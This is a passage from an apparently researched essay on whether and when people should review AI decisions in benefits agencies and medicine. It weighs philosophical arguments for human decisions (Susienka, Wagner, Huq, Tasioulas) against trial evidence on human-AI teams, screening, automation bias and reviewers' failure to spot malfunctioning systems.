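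A fair vote could also lead to a bad decision. Most voters will never request an urgent benefit payment, and the Max Planck research found that they tend to overestimate recipients' trust in AI. A large majority of a council could approve a fraud model whose errors harm a few hundred claimants. Those claimants would need legal rights that a majority cannot remove, or the power, proposed by Abulibdeh and colleagues, to suspend a system.

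Even a good approval process cannot take the mother's note into account. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that algorithms rely on statistical regularities and can therefore mishandle unusual cases, so citizens need officials who can use discretion and give reasons. In the table, Green also leaves such decisions mainly to people. The disagreement is over who must prove that review works, and Green is right to require that proof from the agency.

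However, approval could make an officer more reluctant to override. If he pays the mother despite the flag, he contradicts a system that experts have tested and the council has endorsed. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen suggest part of the answer for hospitals. They propose building the conditions for real review, such as time and authority, into every stage of a system's life, from purchase to retirement. A benefits agency could include the same commitments in the justification it publishes, along with protection for reasoned overrides. If it promised officers 12 minutes per file and gave them seven, the council could suspend the model without proving that any particular officer had stopped reading the files.

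## The case for keeping some decisions human

Some philosophers argue that an agency can wrong a claimant by letting software refuse her payment, even if the refusal is correct, because no person has considered what it will mean for her. They think councils approving fraud models and hospitals testing X-ray software overlook this kind of wrong because they mainly ask whether people will get the right decisions.

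### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, asks what would be missing if AI always reached the same conclusions as human experts. Her argument has four premises:

- People in some roles have duties to particular individuals, as a doctor does to her patients and a judge to the defendant in his court.
- Everyone is entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents.
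- When a decision could change someone's life, showing this respect requires a person to endorse the decision for them in particular, knowing what it will mean for their life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
- AI cannot bear this weight.

She concludes that handing such decisions to AI risks degrading the dignity of the person judged, however accurate the AI is.

Most writing about responsibility gaps is about who should answer for a mistake or a harm, but Susienka's concern also applies when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose an insurer correctly refuses to pay for a treatment that might save a patient's life, because her policy doesn't cover it. The medical director bears the weight of the decision if he reads the file, understands that she may die and still judges that the refusal is right, but not if he only signs a letter that passes on the software's conclusion.

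It can seem odd that a decision respects the patient only if a person makes it, since she might receive the same letter if an AI decided. Susienka's answer is partly that whoever makes the decision should also communicate it. A call from a director who knows the case would show the patient that someone had thought about her.

The premise about AI is open to dispute. Susienka accepts that AI agents pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but argues that they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. She adds that even an AI system that could bear moral weight would lack the obligations people have to one another. This second argument is weaker, because a new doctor acquires duties to patients when she takes the job, and Susienka does not explain why such an AI system could not do the same.

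She also considers the objection that a single AI judge would treat everyone as equals, since it would apply one standard to all. She replies that equal treatment is not enough, because the system could treat everyone alike without recognising anyone.

### What the decision-maker loses

The person who hands over the decision also loses something. Susienka borrows the idea of "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies start to break down when people feel their contribution no longer matters. She fears that officials and citizens who leave hard decisions to AI will stop seeing the results as theirs and let their moral capacities weaken.

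Making decisions also shows people what their rules do. If the rules require a benefits officer to refuse a woman because her addresses don't match, and he has just read that she fled a violent partner, he has a reason to ask whether the rule is a good one. Software could apply the same rule repeatedly without anyone questioning it. Schmitz and Bryson make a similar point about officials who question instructions, but they worry about the state, whereas Susienka thinks the officer himself is worse off. She offers no data on whether people lose these capacities.

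### Does AI advice already cause the loss?

Susienka's title refers to what happens "when AI decides", but most hospitals and benefits offices use AI only for advice. Her argument allows this in principle. The hospital doctor can read the software's recommendation, think about the man's wife and tell him, "I want to admit you, and I know that means leaving her." The doctor has made the recommendation her own. If she tells him only that the system recommends admission, she is reporting an output, which in Susienka's view falls short of moral responsibility.

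Susienka nevertheless doubts that a human reviewer will usually be enough. Reviewers are under pressure to conform, and an employer that bought AI to save time has little reason to ease that pressure. She thinks the loss can begin when an employer heavily rewards doctors or judges for relying on AI, even if they still formally make the decisions. A speech published by Judiciary UK (2024) reports a similar worry from the French judge Marc Clément about machines that "advise" officials on what to decide.

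So the loss depends on what the reviewer does with the advice, and an agency's records rarely show that.

### Care that continues after the decision

Nils-Frederic Wagner's argument in *Why care resists coding* is about what happens between a patient and a carer over time. He says care has at least three elements: responding to a patient's needs as they change, attending to her as a particular person, and being answerable for how one interprets and meets those needs. He also distinguishes caring about someone, which is possible at a distance, from caring for them, which involves a continuing relationship. A chatbot can express concern, but it cannot be answerable for the patient's care.

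His example is a patient who goes home from hospital and receives automated messages about pain, fever and medication. The system may catch warning signs and pass them on. Suppose the man with pneumonia has gone home with tablets and replies that he is "managing". A nurse who knew about his wife might suspect that he is exhausted from looking after her, and ask. The automated system uses fixed thresholds, which his reply may not meet.

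Wagner accepts AI that assists clinicians who remain answerable, and he largely leaves image-classification software out of his argument. He objects to AI that replaces the relationship between clinician and patient. He worries that hospitals will gradually lower their standard of good care to "procedural adequacy", so that a patient who has received all her scheduled messages counts as well cared for.

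Some of Wagner's evidence comes from research on touch. In one experiment, people found a human's touch more comforting than a robot's even when the physical contact was identical. Wagner acknowledges that such studies do not show that only human touch can help. They also measure comfort rather than accountability, and a patient could find a chatbot comforting even though nobody is answerable for what it tells him.

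### A qualified right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) argues that people rightly care about how others reach decisions as well as about the results. He suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, and that patients may not mind whether it comes from a doctor or a program. In criminal sentencing, however, a defendant facing a robot judge would lose the reciprocity between fellow citizens that Tasioulas considers central to the rule of law, even though the robot might be less biased than a human judge.

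The hospital doctor faces both kinds of question. Whether the man has pneumonia is a question of fact, and on Tasioulas's view the software could perhaps answer it alone. Whether he should leave his wife to be treated in hospital may have more than one acceptable answer. Tasioulas thinks leaving such choices to people preserves a valuable form of autonomy, although he accepts that public decisions also need consistency. In medicine, however, autonomy seems to be a stronger reason to let the patient choose, with the doctor's help, than to let the doctor choose.

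In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) propose a "qualified" right under which the law would bar AI from making certain decisions and could permit it to make others, as long as people could opt out or appeal. Some lawyers argue that existing rights already include part of this. According to Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use*, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN expert on judicial independence, holds that the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge.

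### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) examines decisions in which the state gives someone a benefit or imposes a burden, and rejects each of the main arguments for a right to a human decision. Green correctly cites him as doubting a general right, while Susienka wrongly cites him as another advocate.

Huq denies that human decisions are necessarily more dignified than automated ones. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in a hurry or dislikes her. He thinks many people on benefits, who already face stigma, might find an impersonal system less humiliating.

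Huq argues that appealing automated decisions to a person can do more harm than good. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee discovered the error. Her case seems to show why people need human review, but Huq points out that people the system correctly refused will also appeal, and some will win. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, published in Psyche, gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's deservedly low grades raised.

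Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. On appeal, officers pay 40 of the wrongly refused claims and 60 of the rightly refused ones, so they correct 40 errors and add 60. As with overrides, the appeals are still worthwhile if wrongly refusing a claim does three times as much harm as wrongly paying one.

Susienka says a patient deserves a judgment about her own case, not a report about people like her. Huq doubts that this distinguishes people from machines, because people also generalise and a program can use facts about an individual. But he thinks evidence about the individual matters more when blaming someone for a past act, while statistical evidence is often good enough for predictions. If a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, its owner can reasonably bet that it is blue now, but a friend who looks at it has evidence that would have been different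 if the screen were red. A fraud score may therefore be a fair reason to check the mother's file but a poor reason to conclude that she lied.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of performance. Courts and regulators would examine the whole system rather than recheck cases one at a time.

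However, Huq excludes decisions with an ethical element, which he thought machines could not make effectively then or in the foreseeable future. That exclusion covers much of what doctors and benefits officers do, so in practice he and Susienka may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The main difference is that Huq's exclusion rests on the limits of the technology, so a system that made good ethical judgments would weaken it, while Susienka would still object.

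### Tired officials and accurate machines

The hardest case for Susienka is an official who has stopped paying attention. Zacka's blank stare gave the man with two screaming children little recognition, even though it came from a person. Susienka could reply that an official who ignores a claimant fails in a duty, and that a better-run office could help him do better. That is a good reason to improve the office, but it does little for a claimant who would have to choose today between seven minutes of a hostile officer's time and a correct automatic payment. If the official lacks the time to read the file or the authority to change the result, a right to a human decision may guarantee only that a person signs it.

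Making accurate decisions is also a way of respecting people. Suppose AI would make 20 serious errors in 1,000 treatment decisions and doctors would make 50. Leaving the decisions to doctors would then lead to 30 more serious errors, and the patients affected could fairly complain that the hospital had not taken their interests seriously. Susienka assumes equal accuracy, so her argument identifies a loss but doesn't show how much accuracy is worth giving up to avoid it. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for instance when the alternative is a long delay.

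A doctor can sometimes rely on software and still exercise moral agency. If she has good evidence that the software reads X-rays better than she does, she can accept its diagnosis, decide with the patient what to do about it, and answer for that decision. This is harder for a benefits officer if the software's output is itself a refusal, because that leaves him little to decide.

It is also hard to say which decisions are important enough to keep human. Susienka suggests those about liberty, health and relationships, and leaves the details to public debate. But health decisions include repeat prescriptions as well as end-of-life care. An urgent benefit payment may look routine to the office, but it could determine whether the mother can stay away from her partner. Nobody knows this until they open the note, so a rule that sorts decisions by type could send her claim to a machine. A right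 to appeal would help her only if she knew about it and felt able to use it.

### What patients accept

Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports the results of a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults. It found that 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. The survey also asked about two specific tasks:

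| Share of patients comfortable | AI decides, doctor can override | Doctor decides with help from AI | No doctor involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing medical images | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Choosing medication | 49% | 45% | 11% |

Patients seem to care a lot about whether a doctor can step in, and much less about whether the doctor or the AI decides first. That difference matters to Susienka, because a doctor who could override a decision but never looks at it has not borne the weight of deciding. The reported questions do not distinguish doctors who review decisions carefully from those who approve everything.

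In a separate survey of 1,007 clinicians, only 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Thompson describes a 20-point gap between patients and doctors, but this compares a share of patients with the share of clinicians who made that guess about their patients, which are different measures.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. When Pew offered a final human review as an option, 47% chose it for diagnosis and another 3% would let AI diagnose alone. Resistance was strongest for insurance claims, where 46% wanted AI to play no part, compared with 18% for scheduling appointments.

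A hospital can use these surveys to predict what patients will tolerate, but not to decide what it owes them. Tasioulas points out that preferences may rest on prejudice or false information, or may be adaptations to oppression. A claimant whom officials have always treated badly might prefer a machine because she no longer expects better from people. Preferences can also change. Huq suggests that today's children may grow up to find automated decisions ordinary. On Susienka's view, the loss would then be harder to notice but no smaller.

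Susienka would not stop people from choosing an AI judge. Such a choice may waive a person's own claim to recognition, but it cannot make up for what doctors, judges and officials lose if so many people choose AI that those professionals rarely have to make hard decisions themselves.

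## The case for letting AI decide where it is more accurate

Opponents of all these safeguards think AI should decide wherever it is more accurate than people. Their argument is moral as well as practical. If reviewers make an accurate system's decisions worse, some patients will get the wrong treatment and some claimants will lose payments because the law required a review.

In the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that AI alone will soon outperform doctors, whether or not they use AI, at tasks such as diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skill. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they point to chess,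 where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs the AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Three numbers determine whether review reduces errors. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, the errors she misses remain, which is *e* × (1 − *c*), and she adds new ones, which is (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review therefore helps only if:

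*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose software reads 1,000 X-rays with an error rate of 5%, so it makes 50 errors. A doctor corrects 40% of them, which leaves 30, but she also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct readings, which adds 28.5 errors on average. Her review therefore raises the total from 50 to 58.5. To break even, she would have to correct 57% of the software's errors or wrongly override only about 2.1% of its correct readings.

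The same doctor can be valuable with weak software and harmful with good software:

| AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

The table assumes that she behaves the same way whatever software she has. In practice, she might override less often once she learned that the software was good, but then she would probably miss more of its errors. Emanuel and his co-authors expect people to override too much. They cite research on algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. About three-quarters of the studies found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts.

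### Goals, limits and appeals

Supporters of this view can also argue that it protects moral agency. Before the AI handles any cases, people would decide which mistakes matter most, which cases the AI must pass to a person and how people can appeal. These decisions require moral judgement, and officials could make them with more time and better evidence than a benefits officer has for a single file.

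The officer might benefit too. At 60 files a day, he has seven minutes for each. If the AI pays 40 clear claims without him, he has 21 minutes for each of the other 20, which is enough to read a note about a violent partner and phone the claimant. The agency could also let the AI approve claims but never refuse them, as Arizona's law lets insurers do. Susienka's main concern was refusals that nobody had considered, and this rule would prevent them.

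### Do doctors with AI beat AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, people working with AI did no better than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved results where people were better than the AI, but made them worse where the AI was better.

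*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, found a similar pattern. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

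*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known trial of AI in medicine, but it is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-4. In late 2023, 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. Graders scored how well the doctors weighed the evidence for several diagnoses, as well as whether they chose the right one. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the researchers had carefully developed its instructions, while more than half of the doctors had never used such tools or used them less than once a month.

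Better ways of working with AI have since narrowed the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a customised version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the clinician's and pointed out where they disagreed. The clinicians did much better than without AI, and the AI's remaining lead over them was small enough to be due to chance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians questions about skin conditions, showed them an AI system's answers with sources, and let them change their own answers. The table adds two other trials from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). The scores measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

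| Task and AI system | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, GPT-4 | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Listing possible diagnoses, a Google model | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, customised GPT-4 (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Questions on skin conditions, Llama 4 with sources (Chanda and colleagues) | 71% | 83% | 88% |

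Doctors scored higher with AI than without it in every row, although the small difference in the first may be chance, but they did not outscore the AI in any row. Review improves on the AI's accuracy only if doctors avoid more of its errors than they add of their own, and in the skin study they did not. Its counts imply that the AI's answer was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right. They made 128 errors, 36 more than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. They had answered each question themselves before seeing the AI's answer, so the result may differ for reviewers who see it first.

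The problem persisted with a stronger model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based 100 test cases on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, then asked 101 US generalists to write plans for some of these cases, with and without GPT-5.4. The doctors wrote better plans with the AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Their conversations with it averaged only 1.8 exchanges, and they often left out its good recommendations. If they had added everything it suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone.

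So doctors do have something to add, but it is hard to combine with what the AI offers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses on written cases, because people and AI make different errors. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 result and attributes the teams' poor results to experiments that neglected how people learn. If that is right, reviewers might improve if they found out which of their overrides were correct, though a benefits officer rarely finds out whether a claimant he refused was honest.

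An AI system can also review another's work. Wu and colleagues found that this could improve advice if a strong model gave the final answer. They also found that teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models checking themselves. An agency that wants a second check only for accuracy may therefore not need a person to do it, but it would still need someone to be responsible for the result.

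### Breast and eye screening

The largest trial of AI in screening supports dividing the work between people and AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard method or to AI-supported screening, in which AI chose whether one or two radiologists would read the scan and highlighted suspicious areas for them. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in an interim analysis, about 90% of the AI group's scans went to a single radiologist.

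*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. False positives hardly changed, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The extra cancers detected could in principle be ones that would never have caused harm, so it also matters whether screening still missed dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counts the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening was due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

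The MASAI trial had no AI-only group. A radiologist still read every scan, as defenders of human review can point out, so the trial cannot show that the radiologists improved on AI alone or settle whether most scans need a human reader at all. An earlier Swedish study, which AuntMinnie describes, found that AI alone was on a par with two radiologists. MASAI is best read as evidence that most scans do not need a second human reader.

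In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an autonomous system screened for retinal damage, and no specialist re-read its results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the system correctly identified 87.2% of people with retinal damage and 90.7% of people without it. It would miss about 13 of every 100 people with the damage. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative, because patients who cannot see a specialist may not be examined at all.

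AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this is because a radiologist can quickly inspect a highlighted spot, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, review is most likely to pass the test above when AI points to something specific that a person can check.

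*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar to let AI read the scans it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure themselves. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI advice brought no improvement on average because the radiologists gave it too little weight.

### Decisions without an agreed right answer

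In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. That is his view of what patients are owed, but it does not answer the argument that a more accurate AI would make fewer mistakes. A better reply is that comparing AI's mistakes with people's requires someone to know which decisions were wrong.

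Follow-up can often show whether a patient had pneumonia, but not what doctors should have done about it. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes its treatment questions as having "no clear right answers", so the researchers scored doctors against answers that a panel of experts had agreed on. A higher score therefore means closer agreement with the panel. Expert agreement is often a good standard. In Wu and colleagues' study, specialists' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions were close 95.5% of the time. But they rated only medical harm to the patient. If the hospital doctor sends the man with pneumonia home because his wife has dementia, a panel like this could count her decision as a wrong override, and *f* would rise because she had noticed something the panel did not score.

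Eligibility decisions have the same problem. There is a right answer to whether a claimant's income is below a limit, but there may not be one to whether her need is urgent enough for an exception. Supporters of AI decisions could reply that officials should define "urgent" in advance. An agency could then automate the cases officials expected, but others would still fall outside the definition because, as Lipsky and Simon argue, no rulebook covers every case.

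Even a score that everyone accepts may not measure what patients need. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. Ranji, a physician who replied to the *JAMA* essay, wants comparisons of AI and doctors that measure what happens to real patients.

### Unusual patients and claimants

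An AI system can be more accurate than officers on average but much less accurate for a small group. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims are ordinary and 50 come from people who have just fled their homes. The AI gets 2% of the ordinary claims and 40% of the others wrong, a total of 39 errors. Officers working alone get 6% of both groups wrong, a total of 60. Replacing the officers with the AI would reduce errors overall, but errors for people who had fled would rise from three to 20.

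The agency should therefore apply the test separately to each group. If reviewers again correct 40% of errors and wrongly override 3% of correct outputs, the results are as follows:

| What officers review | Errors in ordinary claims | Errors in claims from people who fled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Every claim | 39 | 13 | 52 |
| Only claims from people who fled | 19 | 13 | 32 |

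Reviewing every file is the worst choice and reviewing the right 50 is the best, but those 50 are hard to find. Rajpurkar's proposal relies on the AI's confidence, but a model with no input for domestic violence could be confident and wrong about cases that involve it. Irrelevant details can also lead AI systems to make mistakes. When Wu and colleagues changed facts in their cases that did not affect the right advice, every model performed worse.

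### Control upstream can be empty too

Moving human judgement from individual cases to goals and limits helps only if someone exercises that judgement. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which was supposed to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a later test on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors on the wards had not recognised this because they saw one alert at a time, and the hospitals that adopted the model had not found out either.

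Officials can also choose the wrong goal. Another American algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm left out many Black patients. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so it could have qualified under a rule that let AI decide wherever it was more accurate.

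Appeals would not have fixed either system. A patient whose sepsis the software missed has no decision to appeal, and a patient the cost algorithm passed over may never learn that extra care existed. Where people can appeal, Huq's warning about wrongly decided appeals applies, so an agency that removed reviewers because they lowered accuracy would also have to test whether its appeals officers lower it.

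## Can professionals tell when the AI is wrong?

Review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, so they must be able to recognise when the AI is wrong. They can fail in two ways. A doctor may accept one wrong diagnosis from software that is usually right, or keep trusting software that no longer works properly.

### Heart sounds and a failing system

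In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI system that breaks down during use. Of their 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and most of the others were junior doctors. Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations themselves so that 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten.

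Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did better than the AI once it began to fail, so they must have rejected some of its wrong recommendations. But half of them also classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and these unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. The bad advice made participants less accurate than they would have been without it. They also added nothing while the system worked well, because the AI alone would have scored 90% in the first block.

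After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. Yet the last ten recommendations were all wrong, and the researchers had deliberately mismatched the heartbeat's picture and sound as an extra warning.

Asking people to judge first, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help. In the last block, participants who had classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, about what they would get by guessing between the two possible answers. Those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time.

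The participants who judged first also lost confidence in their unaided answers sooner than participants lost trust in the AI, although those answers had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. They suggest that people who disagreed with a system advertised as 96% accurate doubted themselves instead of the system. If that is right, a doctor whose hospital gives her the time and authority to override the AI could still lack the confidence to do it.

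Everyone in the study went through the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. Few real systems fail as quickly or as completely as this one did, and a slower decline would probably be even harder to spot.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

Participants in the heart-sound study did not learn after each recording whether they had been right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors do better when they can see the results of their decisions. In two experiments, 223 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

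The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
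|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The physicians gave almost the same ratings to a drug that raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points and to one that had no effect. In the first experiment, following the labels led the average physician to treat ten fewer of the 30 patients in the "less sensitive" group, which would mean about five fewer recoveries.

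One reason is that the physicians' own choices shaped the evidence they saw. With the useless drug, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of them recovered. About five of the seven or so she left untreated also recovered. The recovery rates are the same, but 16 recoveries after treatment make a stronger impression than five without it. Vinas and colleagues call the result an illusion of causality. A fraud team that investigates only flagged claims has a worse version of this problem, because it finds some fraud among them but never learns how much there is among the rest.

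The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental. Most doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may therefore have been reasonable. These circumstances excuse the treatment decisions better than the ratings, which the physicians could have based on the recoveries they had just watched. The problem may also have little to do with AI, since the same team had earlier found a similar pattern among internet volunteers without describing the classification as AI-based.

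### One wrong suggestion at a time

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues that the European Data Protection Supervisor cites, is the usual benchmark for automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists had to place each mammogram in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The first ten mammograms came with correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

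| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures show that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but they are a poor estimate of what happens in a clinic. Sánchez notes that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for anyone. The gap between the columns may also partly reflect the benefit of correct suggestions, so it does not measure how much the wrong ones reduced accuracy compared with unaided reading.

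Experience gave more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of nine readers. On some brain scans, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time when they saw the false alarms. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable 63% of the time with or without AI.

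But experts may also resist good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining images of the oesophagus disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases, and the experienced ones were especially reluctant to trust it. Experience may therefore partly make people keep to their own opinion whether or not the AI is right, so whether it helps or does harm depends on how good the system is.

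An AI system can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On scans where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This error is hard to guard against because double-checking every alert does not lead a reader to recheck scans without one.

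Training does not reliably protect professionals from AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half.

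Those averages cover all six cases, so the damage in the three with errors was probably about twice as large. It matters little here that GPT-4o is now an old model, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. The lack of an untrained group, which Sánchez notes, is more serious, because the course may have helped somewhat and the trial could not have detected it.

### Child-welfare workers who resisted wrong scores

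The best evidence that professionals can resist a faulty system comes from real decisions made with the Allegheny County model that Green discusses. The county's call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them the model, which scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the screen marks the investigation as "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without investigating.

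The county later found that a technical fault had set some of the model's inputs to zero, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

The workers investigated 66% of all reports marked "mandatory", but only 57% of those the system had marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When social workers then visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and for 15% of the others, so the call workers seem to have picked out many of the right reports.

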